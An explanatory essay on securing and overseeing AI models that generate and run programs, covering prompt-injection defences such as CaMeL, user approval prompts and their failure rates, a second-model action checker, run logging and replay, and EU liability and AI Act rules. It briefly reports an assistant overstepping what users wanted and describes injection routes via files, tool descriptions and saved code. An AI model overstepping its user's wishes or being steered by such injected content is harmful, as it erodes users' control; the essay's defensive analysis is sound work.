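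A model may also get around the design while trying to help. One banking task asks the assistant to follow the instructions in a file precisely. With CaMeL's policies off, the planning model wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool the instruction named. The program was fixed in advance, as CaMeL requires, but the file's contents determined which tools it called.

Even in a sensible program, the data may determine which steps run. Suppose the Dallas program books K101 if K422 is sold out. Anyone who can make K422 appear sold out can cost the user $60. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count this as a failure of CaMeL, since the attack adds no new steps to the program.

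Some newer systems let the model read data and write more code, and use strict types to keep private or untrusted values away from dangerous calls. Garby and colleagues report that one of them, TypeGuard, resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's messaging tasks. With its policies on, it completed only eight of the 21 ordinary tasks, compared with 15 without them. CaMeL completed seven with policies. Letting the model read more therefore didn't remove the conflict between security and usefulness. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 authors from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that accepts this conflict and proposes designs that deliberately prevent an assistant from solving arbitrary tasks.

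A builder can apply a similar limit to part of an assistant. An assistant can compare flights without trusting free text, so a single program under strict rules can handle that task. If the user wants the assistant to act on an email, the assistant could extract the proposed action and show it to the user instead of carrying it out.

### False data and the work of writing policies

Tracking where a value came from doesn't show whether it is true. In the case of Emma's passkey, CaMeL would correctly record that the value came from the passkey tool. A policy might stop the program from using that value to grant access, but there would be no reason to block a search that only reads the database. If the seat guide gives a cramped seat a pitch of 40 inches, CaMeL prevents that number from adding a step to the program, but the program still recommends the seat.

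CaMeL also treats tool descriptions as trustworthy, because the planning model needs them to write the program. The misleading descriptions that Felendler and colleagues used could therefore change the program even under CaMeL. Developers would still have to review the descriptions.

Someone also has to write the policies. For AgentDojo's simulated tools, Nikolaou and colleagues used 28 policies for functions that change something and labels for the results of 46 other functions. A real service may have hundreds of operations, and one label per operation is often too crude. A calendar entry's description may be trustworthy if the user wrote it but not if a guest did, so each entry needs its own label.

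Tallam and Miller warn that large organisations would end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies, and recommend shared rules that developers can test. Willison worries that users would have to think about security policies, which he finds difficult even after two decades of working on application security. He hopes for good defaults instead. For an assistant that combines everyday services, a developer could start with the few calls that pay, send, publish or delete, and allow only recipients that the user has named or saved. Companies could label their own data, but the assistant can't rely on labels from a service that an attacker may control.

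## Letting users understand and approve what they cannot read

When a policy blocks an email because the address is new, the assistant can show the user the address and ask for approval. The user can probably judge the address but not the program that found it.

Many assistants never display the program they write, and most users couldn't read it if it were shown. People who can read code rarely have the time, since an average task in AppWorld takes about 50 lines, which is too much to study for an everyday request.

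A button that reveals the code helps only users who can program and have a few minutes to read it. People who can't read code need to see what the program does in another form, such as a description or a table. Users without time need fewer questions, each about something they can judge quickly, while software enforces limits on everything else. These remedies can conflict, because a plain-English explanation of every line of a 50-line program would be longer than the code.

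### Four ways to show the Dallas program

The Dallas program checks five flights and ranks K422 first, at $210 including the seat fee. Two possible bugs in it are good tests of anything the assistant might show the user. If the program mistakes inches for centimetres, it finds no suitable seat. If it reads only the first page of flights, it recommends K101 for $270.

The shortest thing to show is a restatement in plain language:

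```
I looked up Shaquille O'Neal's height, searched the flights from
San Francisco to Dallas on 20 October, and listed the cheapest ones
that have a seat with enough legroom for him.
```

The same restatement would fit both faulty programs. An empty list might make a user suspicious, but nothing in the restatement would show that the units are wrong, and the user would have no sign that a page is missing.

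A list of steps and sources gives more away, especially if software fills in the numbers from the actual run:

```
1. Player directory: height 216 cm
2. Legroom needed: 45% of height = 97 cm
3. Flight search: 5 flights on 2 pages
4. Seat guide: roomiest seat on each flight
5. Left out: 1 sold out, 1 too cramped
6. Sorted by fare plus seat fee
```

The user can now object to the 45 per cent rule, which the model made up. If the program used the wrong units, line 5 would count four flights as too cramped and one as sold out, and the user might wonder why no seat was big enough. If the program missed a page, line 3 would be "3 flights on 1 page", which looks normal. The fault would be much easier to notice if the flight search supplied the total and the line became "3 of 5 flights".

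A table of intermediate results shows what happened to each flight:

| Flight | Fare plus seat fee | Roomiest seat | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K101 | $270 | 99 cm | 97 cm | Suitable |
| K205 | $195 | 89 cm | 97 cm | Too cramped |
| K318 | – | 102 cm | 97 cm | Sold out |
| K422 | $210 | 102 cm | 97 cm | Suitable |
| K530 | $320 | 99 cm | 97 cm | Suitable |

This gives the user the best chance of noticing the wrong units, because the third column would contain values like 39 cm, and no airline puts its seats that close together. The missing page is harder to notice here than in the list, because the table would have three correct rows and a user who has never heard of K422 wouldn't notice that it was absent.

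The last option is a preview of changes. For the search it would be a single line, "No bookings, payments or messages". For the booking that follows, it might be:

```
Buy      K422 to Dallas, 20 October, 1 passenger    $140
Reserve  seat 7C                                     $70
Add      calendar entry "K422 to Dallas"
Total                                               $210
```

A preview lets the user check the date, the number of passengers and the price, so it protects them from an action they didn't want. It hardly protects them from a mistake in the search behind it. If the program had read only one page, the preview would show K101 for $270, and every line would be accurate. If the program had used the wrong units, there would be nothing to book and the user would see no preview.

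### Why a restatement can hide a fault

A model that explains its own program has the user's request in its context as well as the code, so it may describe what the program was meant to do rather than what it does. It may also repeat a misunderstanding. If it misread the seat guide's figures as centimetres when it wrote the program, it will probably do so again in the explanation.

Liu, Sarkar and colleagues avoided this in *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023) by having ordinary software translate the code. In their Excel add-in, a model wrote Python for the user's request. In their example, a journalist has a table showing each astronaut's total hours in space and list of missions, and asks for the average mission length. The model's program divides the hours by the number of times "STS" appears in the list. STS is the label for Space Shuttle flights, so the program doesn't count missions on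 a Russian Soyuz. Joseph Acaba's list has one of each, so the program would give his average as 3,307 hours instead of the correct 1,653.5.

A model might well describe this program as dividing the hours by the number of missions, which is what the journalist wanted. The add-in's software instead produced a clumsy phrase that includes the mistake, "column Space Flight (hr) divided by count 'STS' from column Missions". To test such descriptions, the team gave them back to the model as new requests, and about 85 per cent of the resulting programs produced the same output as the originals. The software could translate only common operations in Python and one data library, and a program that calls several services would need a much larger set of phrases.

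Even an exact description of a program can fail to reveal a fault that depends on the data. A literal description of the Dallas program with the wrong units would be "keep flights where the pitch is at least 45 per cent of the height", which sounds reasonable to anyone who doesn't know that the pitch is in inches and the height in centimetres. *COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that builds initials from the first letters of people's first, middle and last names. The description seems sensible, but in a table of 11 people, the two without a middle name get no initials.

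A builder can avoid part of the problem by taking the facts from the supervisor's log of calls and using the model only to word them. The log shows how many pages the program requested, even if the model's account is wrong. It doesn't show the conversion from inches, which happens inside the program, so to show users a table of intermediate results, the builder needs an interpreter that records the program's variables as it runs.

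### What users noticed in tests

Liu and Sarkar's team gave 24 spreadsheet users three tasks. Half saw the descriptions, which they could edit and submit as new requests, and the other half got general advice on how to word a request. Everyone finished all the tasks, with no significant difference in time or number of attempts, but the descriptions changed how people worked. In a task to find houses that met three criteria, the model often handled only one or two of them. Users with descriptions were better at recognising such an answer as partly right, and in this task they moved on to a next step 11 times, compared with twice in the other group.

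Another task asked how many Super Bowls the city of New Orleans had won. One participant saw from the description that the program was using the "Host City" column, so it was counting games played there, and redirected it to the "Winner" column. This is a good argument for naming sources, because a user who can't read code can still see that the assistant used the wrong data.

Ferdowsi's team tested whether people could find faults by looking at the data. Their tool, ColDeco, adds a "helper column" to the spreadsheet for each intermediate step. It also groups rows that the program treated alike and shows one row from each group. In the Dallas case, the sold-out flight would be in its own group because its fee is missing, so it would stand out even among 40 flights.

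In the test, 24 people inspected four generated columns, with up to seven minutes for each. Two of the columns were correct, and 43 of the 48 verdicts on them were right. The other two had bugs that affected a few rows, and only 20 of the 48 attempts to judge them were right, while 12 were wrong and 16 ran out of time. Participants had the helper columns for half of their tasks and rated them highly, but did no better with them. On one of the faulty columns, two of 12 people reached the right verdict with helper columns and seven of 12 without, though this difference could be due to chance.

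Ferdowsi and colleagues blame the time limit and tentatively conclude that users can diagnose generated code. That conclusion seems generous, because seven minutes is far longer than most people would spend checking an assistant's answer, and 18 of the 24 participants were at least moderately experienced programmers.

Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, observed 22 professional analysts who could consult an explanation, the code and data tables. The analysts often began by asking what the AI had done, and turned to whether the data made sense once they noticed a problem. If an assistant's users do the same, many won't open a table of results unless something in the list of steps looks wrong. Attaching the table to the steps would help, because clicking on "1 too cramped" would then show K205 and its 89 centimetres.

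All these participants worked with data or spreadsheets, and most of Ferdowsi's could program. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested people much more like the users of an everyday assistant. They showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight analyses of a television company's sales, with an explanation of each analysis but not the code. Every task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the top three performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 payment.

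No flaw was consistently noticed, and some that could have led to a bad decision were missed by everyone. In one case, a program meant to find the settings that would maximise the company's sales treated competitors' online advertising as something the company could adjust. People were better at spotting explicit mistakes than omissions, so the Dallas user's missing page is the kind of fault they would be more likely to overlook.

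Virk and Liu then tried clearer formats on another 18 people. One analysis was supposed to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the program had tested only $1,000. Five of ten people noticed this in the original paragraphs, and eight of nine did when the explanation was a list of steps. When the list also offered two alternatives for every step, only four of nine noticed, perhaps because the extra text was technical. (On four of the other tasks, people found more flaws with the alternatives, so the effect isn't consistent.)

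Users could compare the single price with the range in the request, which suggests that people can see something is missing when they have something to compare the result with. Showing the Dallas user "3 of 5 flights" would help in the same way. But the groups were small, and Virk and Liu had corrected the model's explanations by hand wherever they didn't match the code, an advantage that users of a real assistant wouldn't have.

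### How people respond to approval prompts

People in these studies knew that their job was to look for faults. In ordinary use, an assistant that asks for approval interrupts somebody who wants to get on with something else. The best figures on how often people approve in that situation come from Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers. In its manual mode, it asks before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent.

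Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A more informative test is to plant a dangerous command and see who refuses it. A research company hired by Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session the software replaced one approval prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

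The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people at their own computers may be more careful. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the prompts. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during a session, since they were equally low throughout, although hasty testers may have got through more prompts.

Asking users for approval less often can keep their attention from falling to its lowest point, but it doesn't ensure that they catch dangerous commands. In Anthropic's internal use, running Claude Code in a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84 per cent, which would reduce 50 prompts to eight. Yet even the testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands.

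Many users reduce the number of prompts themselves, in riskier ways. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written standing rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language. A rule that always allows Python approves every Python program the model writes, which in code mode means everything it does. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts switched off.

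Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have used a second model by default to check each action. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the same test. The human testers caught only six that it let through, so using both would have raised the total from 937 to 943 of 1,053. The checker receives the user's messages and the commands but not Claude's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that they couldn't lead the checker to a bad decision. That risk is also a good reason for users not to rely on a model's account of its own program.

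The checker can mistake a user's words for consent. In an earlier Anthropic test, it let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. A checker that looks for dangerous actions also isn't designed to stop a flight search that reads only one page.

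Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. They reject 39 per cent of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because a user may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. But they would have to read at least part of the plan to reject it for that reason.

### Approving calls, programs or effects

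An assistant that writes programs can ask for approval at three levels. With 40 flights, the Dallas search makes about 50 calls and the booking makes three more, so the levels compare like this:

| The user approves | Questions | What the user sees | What the user can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | About 53 | One request at a time, with its real values | Anything, after the first dozen |
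| Each program | 2 | Code or a description of it, before the run | A difference between the description and the code |
| Effects only | 1 | The purchase, the seat and the calendar entry | A mistake in the search that led to them |

If the user has to approve every call, code mode loses much of its benefit, because the program has to stop and wait each time. If the user approves the whole program beforehand, they have to do so before some of the important values exist. A program that finds the cheapest flight and buys it could buy any flight in the catalogue, and the user would have to approve it without knowing which.

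Agent Lee, Cloudflare's assistant for managing websites, asks for approval only when its code would change something. Czajkowski, Somaiah and Wilmoth explain in *Introducing Agent Lee* that the model writes code against Cloudflare's API and that a component outside the sandbox classifies the code as reading or writing. Code that only reads runs immediately. Before any other code runs, the user sees a summary in plain language and has to select "Confirm" (Cloudflare, 2026). The model can't skip this step, because the component that holds the API keys enforces it.

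During its test phase, Agent Lee had about 18,000 users and made about 250,000 calls a day, or roughly 14 per user. If users had been asked to approve every call, the average user would have been interrupted about 14 times a day, and the busiest users many more. These figures don't show how many of the calls were writes, how often users refused a write, or whether they read the summaries.

Cloudflare owns the API, so unlike most builders, it can tell which requests change something. An assistant that combines other companies' services can rely only on labels, so it will have to ask users some unnecessary questions about unlabeled calls.

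It is also safer for the supervisor to write the summary than for the model to do so. The supervisor can fill in a fixed form with the values from the pending request, as in the preview of the booking. If the model instead writes "Book the cheapest flight" while the request to the airline contains K530, the user hasn't approved what the supervisor actually sends. The approval should cover only the values in the form, so if the fare rises from $140 to $190 before the purchase goes through, the supervisor should stop and ask again.

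Actions repeated in a loop need a single, combined approval request. A user shouldn't have to approve 80 invoice payments one by one, but "Pay 80 invoices?" leaves out too much. The supervisor could hold the payments until the program has listed them all, then show the total, the largest payment and every payee the user has never paid before. A user can check three or four unusual payments with some care, and the routine ones probably don't need it.

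Asking users to approve a program's effects doesn't check how it reads data, so it can't help when the user only wants an answer. Someone who asks which doors Emma can open, and gets John's doors because a service returned the wrong passkey, never sees an approval request. In the Dallas case, the program that ignores the aircraft's layout would ask for approval, but K205 for $195 looks like a bargain, so the user has every reason to say yes.

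### Whether consent to unread code means anything

Consent to unread code may not be meaningful, because a person has to know roughly what they are agreeing to. A user who can't read the 50 lines of Python above an "Allow" button knows only the description next to it. If the model generated that description, the user is relying on the model's output to judge the model's code. Clicking "Allow" may do little except shift blame to the user. If the program emails a contract to the wrong person, the company can point out that the user approved it.

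People routinely rely on software they have never read. Few customers have seen their banking app's code or would understand it, but they can still meaningfully agree to what the app does for them, such as moving $50 to a friend's account. Arguably, users could approve a generated program in the same way.

A bank's programmers will normally have reviewed and tested its app before a customer opens it, and many other people use the same version. If the app has a million customers and a fault affects one in 10,000, about 100 people could report it, and the bank can then fix it for everyone. By contrast, nobody has reviewed a generated program, and only one person uses it. If one generated program in 10,000 contains a certain fault, the person who gets that program has no other users to report the fault first, and reporting it doesn't fix the next program that contains it.

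Plenty of ordinary software falls short of this standard. Many offices depend on a spreadsheet that a colleague made quickly and nobody checked. But people use it every week, so somebody may eventually notice that a total looks wrong, and they can ask the person who made it. An assistant that saves its working programs for reuse could build up a similar record of repeated use, at least for common requests.

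The assistant's supervisor, sandbox and stubs do have a history, because all its users depend on the same ones. Developers can review and test these parts just as they would a banking app. If a spending limit has held for a million users, it will probably hold for the next one, whatever the generated program contains. So a user can meaningfully agree to a limit, for example that the assistant may buy one ticket to Dallas for 20 October and spend no more than $250. The user understands this limit, and the supervisor can enforce it without knowing how the program works.

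The comparison with ordinary software is therefore a reasonable argument for asking users to approve a program's effects, but a weak one for asking them to approve the program itself. Consent also does little to ensure that an answer is good. A $300 limit would allow K101 at $270 as well as K422 at $210, and a user who approves the purchase can't tell that the program stopped after one page. To catch that kind of error, the user depends on the checks that developers built in and on someone being able to review the run afterwards.

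## Recording, replaying and auditing programs that run once

A company that sells ordinary software can test a release before customers get it. Every customer then runs the same code, so an engineer can investigate a complaint by installing that version. A generated program has no such release, because the next user who asks for a roomy seat to Dallas gets different code.

Asking the same question again doesn't recreate the first run, since both the program and the services' replies may differ. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) points out that even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same program. The provider can explain an answer later only if it recorded the run.

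### What to record

| Part of the record | What it contains | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's words and the earlier conversation | What the user asked for |
| Model | Exact version, instructions and settings | Which system wrote the program |
| Stubs | The descriptions the model read | What the model could have known |
| Program | Every version, including those that failed | Which steps ran |
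| Calls and replies | Inputs, full replies, errors and times | What the services returned |
| Permissions | The tools and limits for this request | What the program was able to do |
| Approvals | The form the user saw, and the response | What the user agreed to |
| Output | What the program printed and what the assistant told the user | Whether the model misreported the result |

The supervisor should write this record, because the generated program can't alter what the supervisor stores. The record leaves out the program's internal calculations, but anyone can repeat those by running the same code on the same replies. If the program reads the clock or draws random numbers, the record must include those values too.

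Logs can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined 2,957 recorded runs of assistants that handled simulated financial cases. The logs listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the software had never sent that setting. The software also rewrote the logs when an assistant's decision changed between runs of the same case, which left the tools' results empty in the cases most worth investigating. A supervisor should therefore log each request as it goes out and never rewrite an entry.

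A provider that holds the only copy of a log could also edit it before a dispute. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) describes his own recorder, which adds a digital signature, a timestamp and an entry in a log that only accepts additions. These measures can reveal later changes to a record, but they can't prove that it was originally complete. By default, the recorder lets the assistant continue if recording fails. That is reasonable for a flight search, but a supervisor that can't write its record should stop before making a payment.

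### A complaint about a cramped seat

Suppose the assistant recommended K205 for $195 and promised 99 centimetres of pitch. The user booked it, and the passenger found only 89. The relevant part of the record looks like this:

```
flights.search(page=1)            K101 (A321, layout 1)
                                  K205 (A321, layout 2)
                                  K318 (B739, layout 1); next page: 2
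flights.search(page=2)            K422, K530; next page: None
seats.roomiest(aircraft="A321")   pitch 39     [for K101]
seats.roomiest(aircraft="A321")   pitch 39     [for K205]
...
printed    (195, 'K205', 99), (210, 'K422', 102), (270, 'K101', 99)
approved   K205 $150, seat $45, total $195
```

The reviewer first compares the program's output with the assistant's answer. They match, so the model reported the result correctly. The flight search gave layout 2 for K205, but the program didn't pass the layout to the seat guide, which assumed layout 1. The approval form showed only the flight and the prices, so the user could not have noticed the mismatch.

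The stub helps explain why the model omitted the layout. If the stub included a warning that the guide assumes layout 1, the model overlooked it. If there was no warning, the description was inadequate, and other models will probably make the same mistake.

Other causes would have left different traces. If the program had asked for layout 2 and received 39, the guide's data would have been wrong. If the flight search had returned layout 1, the airline might have changed the aircraft after the booking. If there had been no call to the guide, the model might have filled in the pitch from memory.

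The record doesn't contain the correct pitch, because the program never requested layout 2. The reviewer has to query the seat guide now, and its data may have changed since the run. Similarly, if a program had read only the first page of results, the reviewer could tell from "next page: 2" in the record that it missed some flights, but not that K422 was one of them or what it cost that day.

### The cost to privacy

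In code mode, a program can process private data without the model reading it. Anthropic also suggests replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders in any result that does go to the model. Software outside the model restores the real values when the program passes them to another service.

A full log undoes much of this protection. A program that searches a year of email for a booking number may print only six characters, but the log of replies contains the whole year's email. Storage is a smaller problem. Chawla and Koul's recorder needed at most 1.44 kilobytes per step, although the replies in their tests were short.

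Their recorder removes secrets before it stores anything, but removing too much makes the record useless. In the case of Emma's doors, a tool returned John's passkey. If the log shows only "[removed]", a reviewer can't discover the swap. If it uses a consistent placeholder such as KEY-7, the reviewer can ask the operator of the door system whose key that is, without learning the key. Someone then has to protect the table that links placeholders to real values, and delete it on time. Storing only a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, doesn't solve the problem either because, as Khatchadourian points out, it can reveal that a value changed but can't explain the change.

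A reasonable compromise is to keep the program, the stubs and the names of the calls for a long time, and the full replies for a shorter one. For a trip, the shorter period should end some weeks after the return date, since passengers may not discover some problems, such as a wrong seat, until they travel. The provider can encrypt the replies and let reviewers open them only after a complaint or for a review sample, provided it has told users about both kinds of access.

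### Replaying a run

A generated program is easier to replay than a series of direct tool calls, because the saved code contains many of the decisions that a model might make differently next time. Software can rerun the program with the saved replies and get the same answer without contacting the model or any service. If the answer differs, something is missing from the record.

Developers can also use replay to test a repair. Chawla and Koul's method, cut-point replay, takes some steps from the record and reruns the others with new code. After the complaint about K205, a developer might change the code behind the seat function's stub so that it rejects any call without a layout. The test would use the recorded program and flight list, run the new code, and pass only if that code rejected the call. The developer could repeat the test after every later change.

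Chawla and Koul tried the method on six incidents they had constructed. In one, an assistant was supposed to trade about $1,000 worth of shares but sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. In all six, the test failed the faulty code and passed the repaired code. A simpler test that took every step from the record couldn't distinguish the two versions, because the repaired code never ran.

The team then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests caught 51. None of the other 141 let the recorded harmful action through, but 110 couldn't have affected the test's verdict on the recorded input, and some of those could matter with a different input. The incidents were very simple, and the team used prepared responses instead of the model's own. The results show that the method works as designed, but not how many faults it would catch in a live assistant.

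Saved replies are enough only while the program makes the same calls. A newly written program may request layout 2 from the seat guide, which has no saved reply. The developer then needs a simulated service that can answer any reasonable call, like the imitation apps in AppWorld.

### Testing many requests and sampling live runs

A test of one generated program provides little information about the next, so developers should test the parts that all requests share (the model, its instructions, the stubs and the supervisor). They should do this with a large set of requests that have simulated services and known answers, and repeat the tests whenever one of those parts changes.

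Developers also have to run each request several times. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one answer nine times in ten and another answer otherwise. The chance that three runs all agree is 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73 per cent. With eight runs, it falls to about 43 per cent. A developer who runs each request three times will therefore usually miss an inconsistency of this size.

Khatchadourian's results support comparing the decisions from repeated runs rather than the sequences of tool calls, though a difference in the calls can still help explain a different decision. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84 per cent of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26 per cent. Many of these differences may be harmless, such as looking up two independent facts in a different order. With another model, three cases had the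 same sequence of tools every time but different decisions.

Test requests can differ from what people actually ask, so the provider should also review a random sample of live runs. Suppose reviewers check 300 runs and find no faults. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that the sample can't rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

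```
(1 - p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 - 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%
```

If reviewers find no faults in a sample of 300 runs, up to about one answer in 100 could still be faulty. For an assistant that handles 100,000 requests a day, that could mean 1,000 faulty answers daily. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 runs and find no faults, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes per run.

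The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every fault. In the spreadsheet tests by Ferdowsi and colleagues, participants judged a faulty column correctly in only 20 of 48 attempts. If reviewers caught faults at that rate, a fault rate of about 2.4 per cent could still produce a clean sample of 300. Reviewers with the full record and more time would probably do better, and a provider can measure their accuracy by adding known faults to the sample.

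A random sample also contains few of the riskiest runs. If 2 per cent of requests involve a payment, a sample of 300 runs includes about six payments, and finding no faults in those six doesn't rule out a fault rate of 39 per cent. The provider should sample payments, messages and deletions separately. Complaints are useful, but they can't replace sampling, because a user who paid $60 too much may never find out.

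### Keeping programs that worked

An assistant can avoid some of this uncertainty by reusing programs. Anthropic suggests that a model save working code as a function and add a file of instructions, creating a "skill" for later tasks. *CodeMem* (Gaurav, Akarsh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar memory, which Felendler and colleagues say stores verified code patterns. *Good to Go* (2026) presents a system that records one run of a recurring task, turns details such as dates into variables and repeats the steps without the model. The system checks certain conditions before saving the routine and has a fallback if a later run fails.

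Reuse makes human review practical. mbgsec's *Code execution with MCP*, a comment on Anthropic's proposal, asks why a new tool has to run immediately, when someone could review it first and assistants could then use it freely within limits. An hour spent reviewing a routine that runs 1,000 times averages 3.6 seconds per run. The first user still has to wait for the review or run an unreviewed program.

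Some evidence suggests that reuse makes assistants more consistent. *Real-Time Procedural Learning From Experience for AI Agents* (2025) reports that memories of earlier successes raised a web-browsing assistant's average success rate from 74.5 to 79.0 per cent on tasks it had completed at least once in five attempts. Those memories guided the model and were not fixed programs, so reusing a reviewed routine might raise the rate by more or less than this.

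One success is a poor reason to save a program. Suppose the Dallas program reads only the first page of results, and all the flights that day fit on one page. The answer is right, so the assistant saves the program, and users on busier days get worse recommendations. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) similarly warns that a coding assistant's long-term memory can amplify errors and outdated information unless it preserves validated experience. An attacker who gets hostile code into the store of saved programs could also affect every later user of the routine.

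A good routine can also go out of date. If the seat guide switches from inches to centimetres and updates its description, a newly written program can account for the change. The saved routine still multiplies by 2.54, so even cramped seats look roomy, and it recommends K205. The assertion that no pitch exceeds 250 centimetres would stop it here, because it would calculate the pitch of K101's seat as 251.

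Each saved routine should therefore come with the versions of the stubs it uses and a set of sample data. When a stub changes, the assistant should stop using the routine until it passes its tests again. Regular test calls to the live services are also necessary, since a service can change its behaviour without changing its description. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) keeps its store of procedures current by continually correcting entries and retiring old ones. A saved routine should still get its permissions separately for each request.

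### Who answers for a harmful result

The record can show where a fault arose, which is a good starting point for deciding who should answer for it:

| What the record shows | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The program left out the layout despite a clear stub | The assistant's provider |
| The guide returned the wrong pitch for layout 2 | The seat guide |
| The guide's own description hid its default layout | The seat guide, and the provider if it chose the guide |
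| The user approved the wrong date on a clear form | The user |
| The supervisor made a purchase the user hadn't approved | The assistant's provider |

This is a practical division, not a statement of law. Users should usually contact the provider first, even when a service is at fault, because the provider holds the record and the user may never have heard of the seat guide. Approving a flight and a price shouldn't count as accepting responsibility for a program the user couldn't read.

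A new European Union directive on product liability covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property, or the loss of data they didn't use professionally. The directive could cover an assistant's deletion of family photographs, but it would not cover a cramped seat, an extra $60, or the loss of PocketOS's business data. EUR-Lex's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) still allows claims under a contract or other national law.

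The maker of a defective component can also be liable if the main manufacturer controlled how it was integrated or connected. Liability may therefore depend on whether the provider selected a service or the user connected it, but courts will have to decide how the rule applies to an assistant. The law firm Reed Smith notes that companies can't exclude this liability by contract, so a disclaimer about generated code wouldn't remove it.

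Records also matter in court. An injured person can ask the court for access to relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. If proving a defect is excessively difficult, the court may require the person to show only that a defect was likely. A provider that deleted the program after running it could struggle to prove that the program was sound.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's duties on record-keeping and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk fields. An assistant that finds flights is very unlikely to be classed as high-risk, but the same technology probably would be if an employer used it to collect information about job applicants and rank them.

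The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to keep automatic logs throughout their lifetime that help people identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The article doesn't mention generated programs or require the full record described here, and its detailed list of minimum log contents applies only to certain biometric systems. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could trace a result to its cause without the program that produced it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient, because many failures involve how people delegate work and oversee it. That is a good reason to record what the user saw and approved.

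Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. The article does not require them to read code. But a stop button is not enough to stop a program safely when a booking is half finished, because the supervisor then has to complete or reverse the booking.

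The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people and to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Someone who uses an assistant privately doesn't have these duties, because the Act's definition of a deployer in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* excludes personal, non-professional use.

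The EU postponed these duties shortly before their original start date of 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. The amending regulation from the Council of the EU (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that weren't ready.

High-risk systems of a type already on the market before the relevant date have no new obligations until their design changes significantly. The regulation's explanation of this exemption doesn't cover systems that write new code for every request. A provider could argue that only the programs vary and the design stays the same, but would find it harder to present replacing the model that writes them as a minor change.
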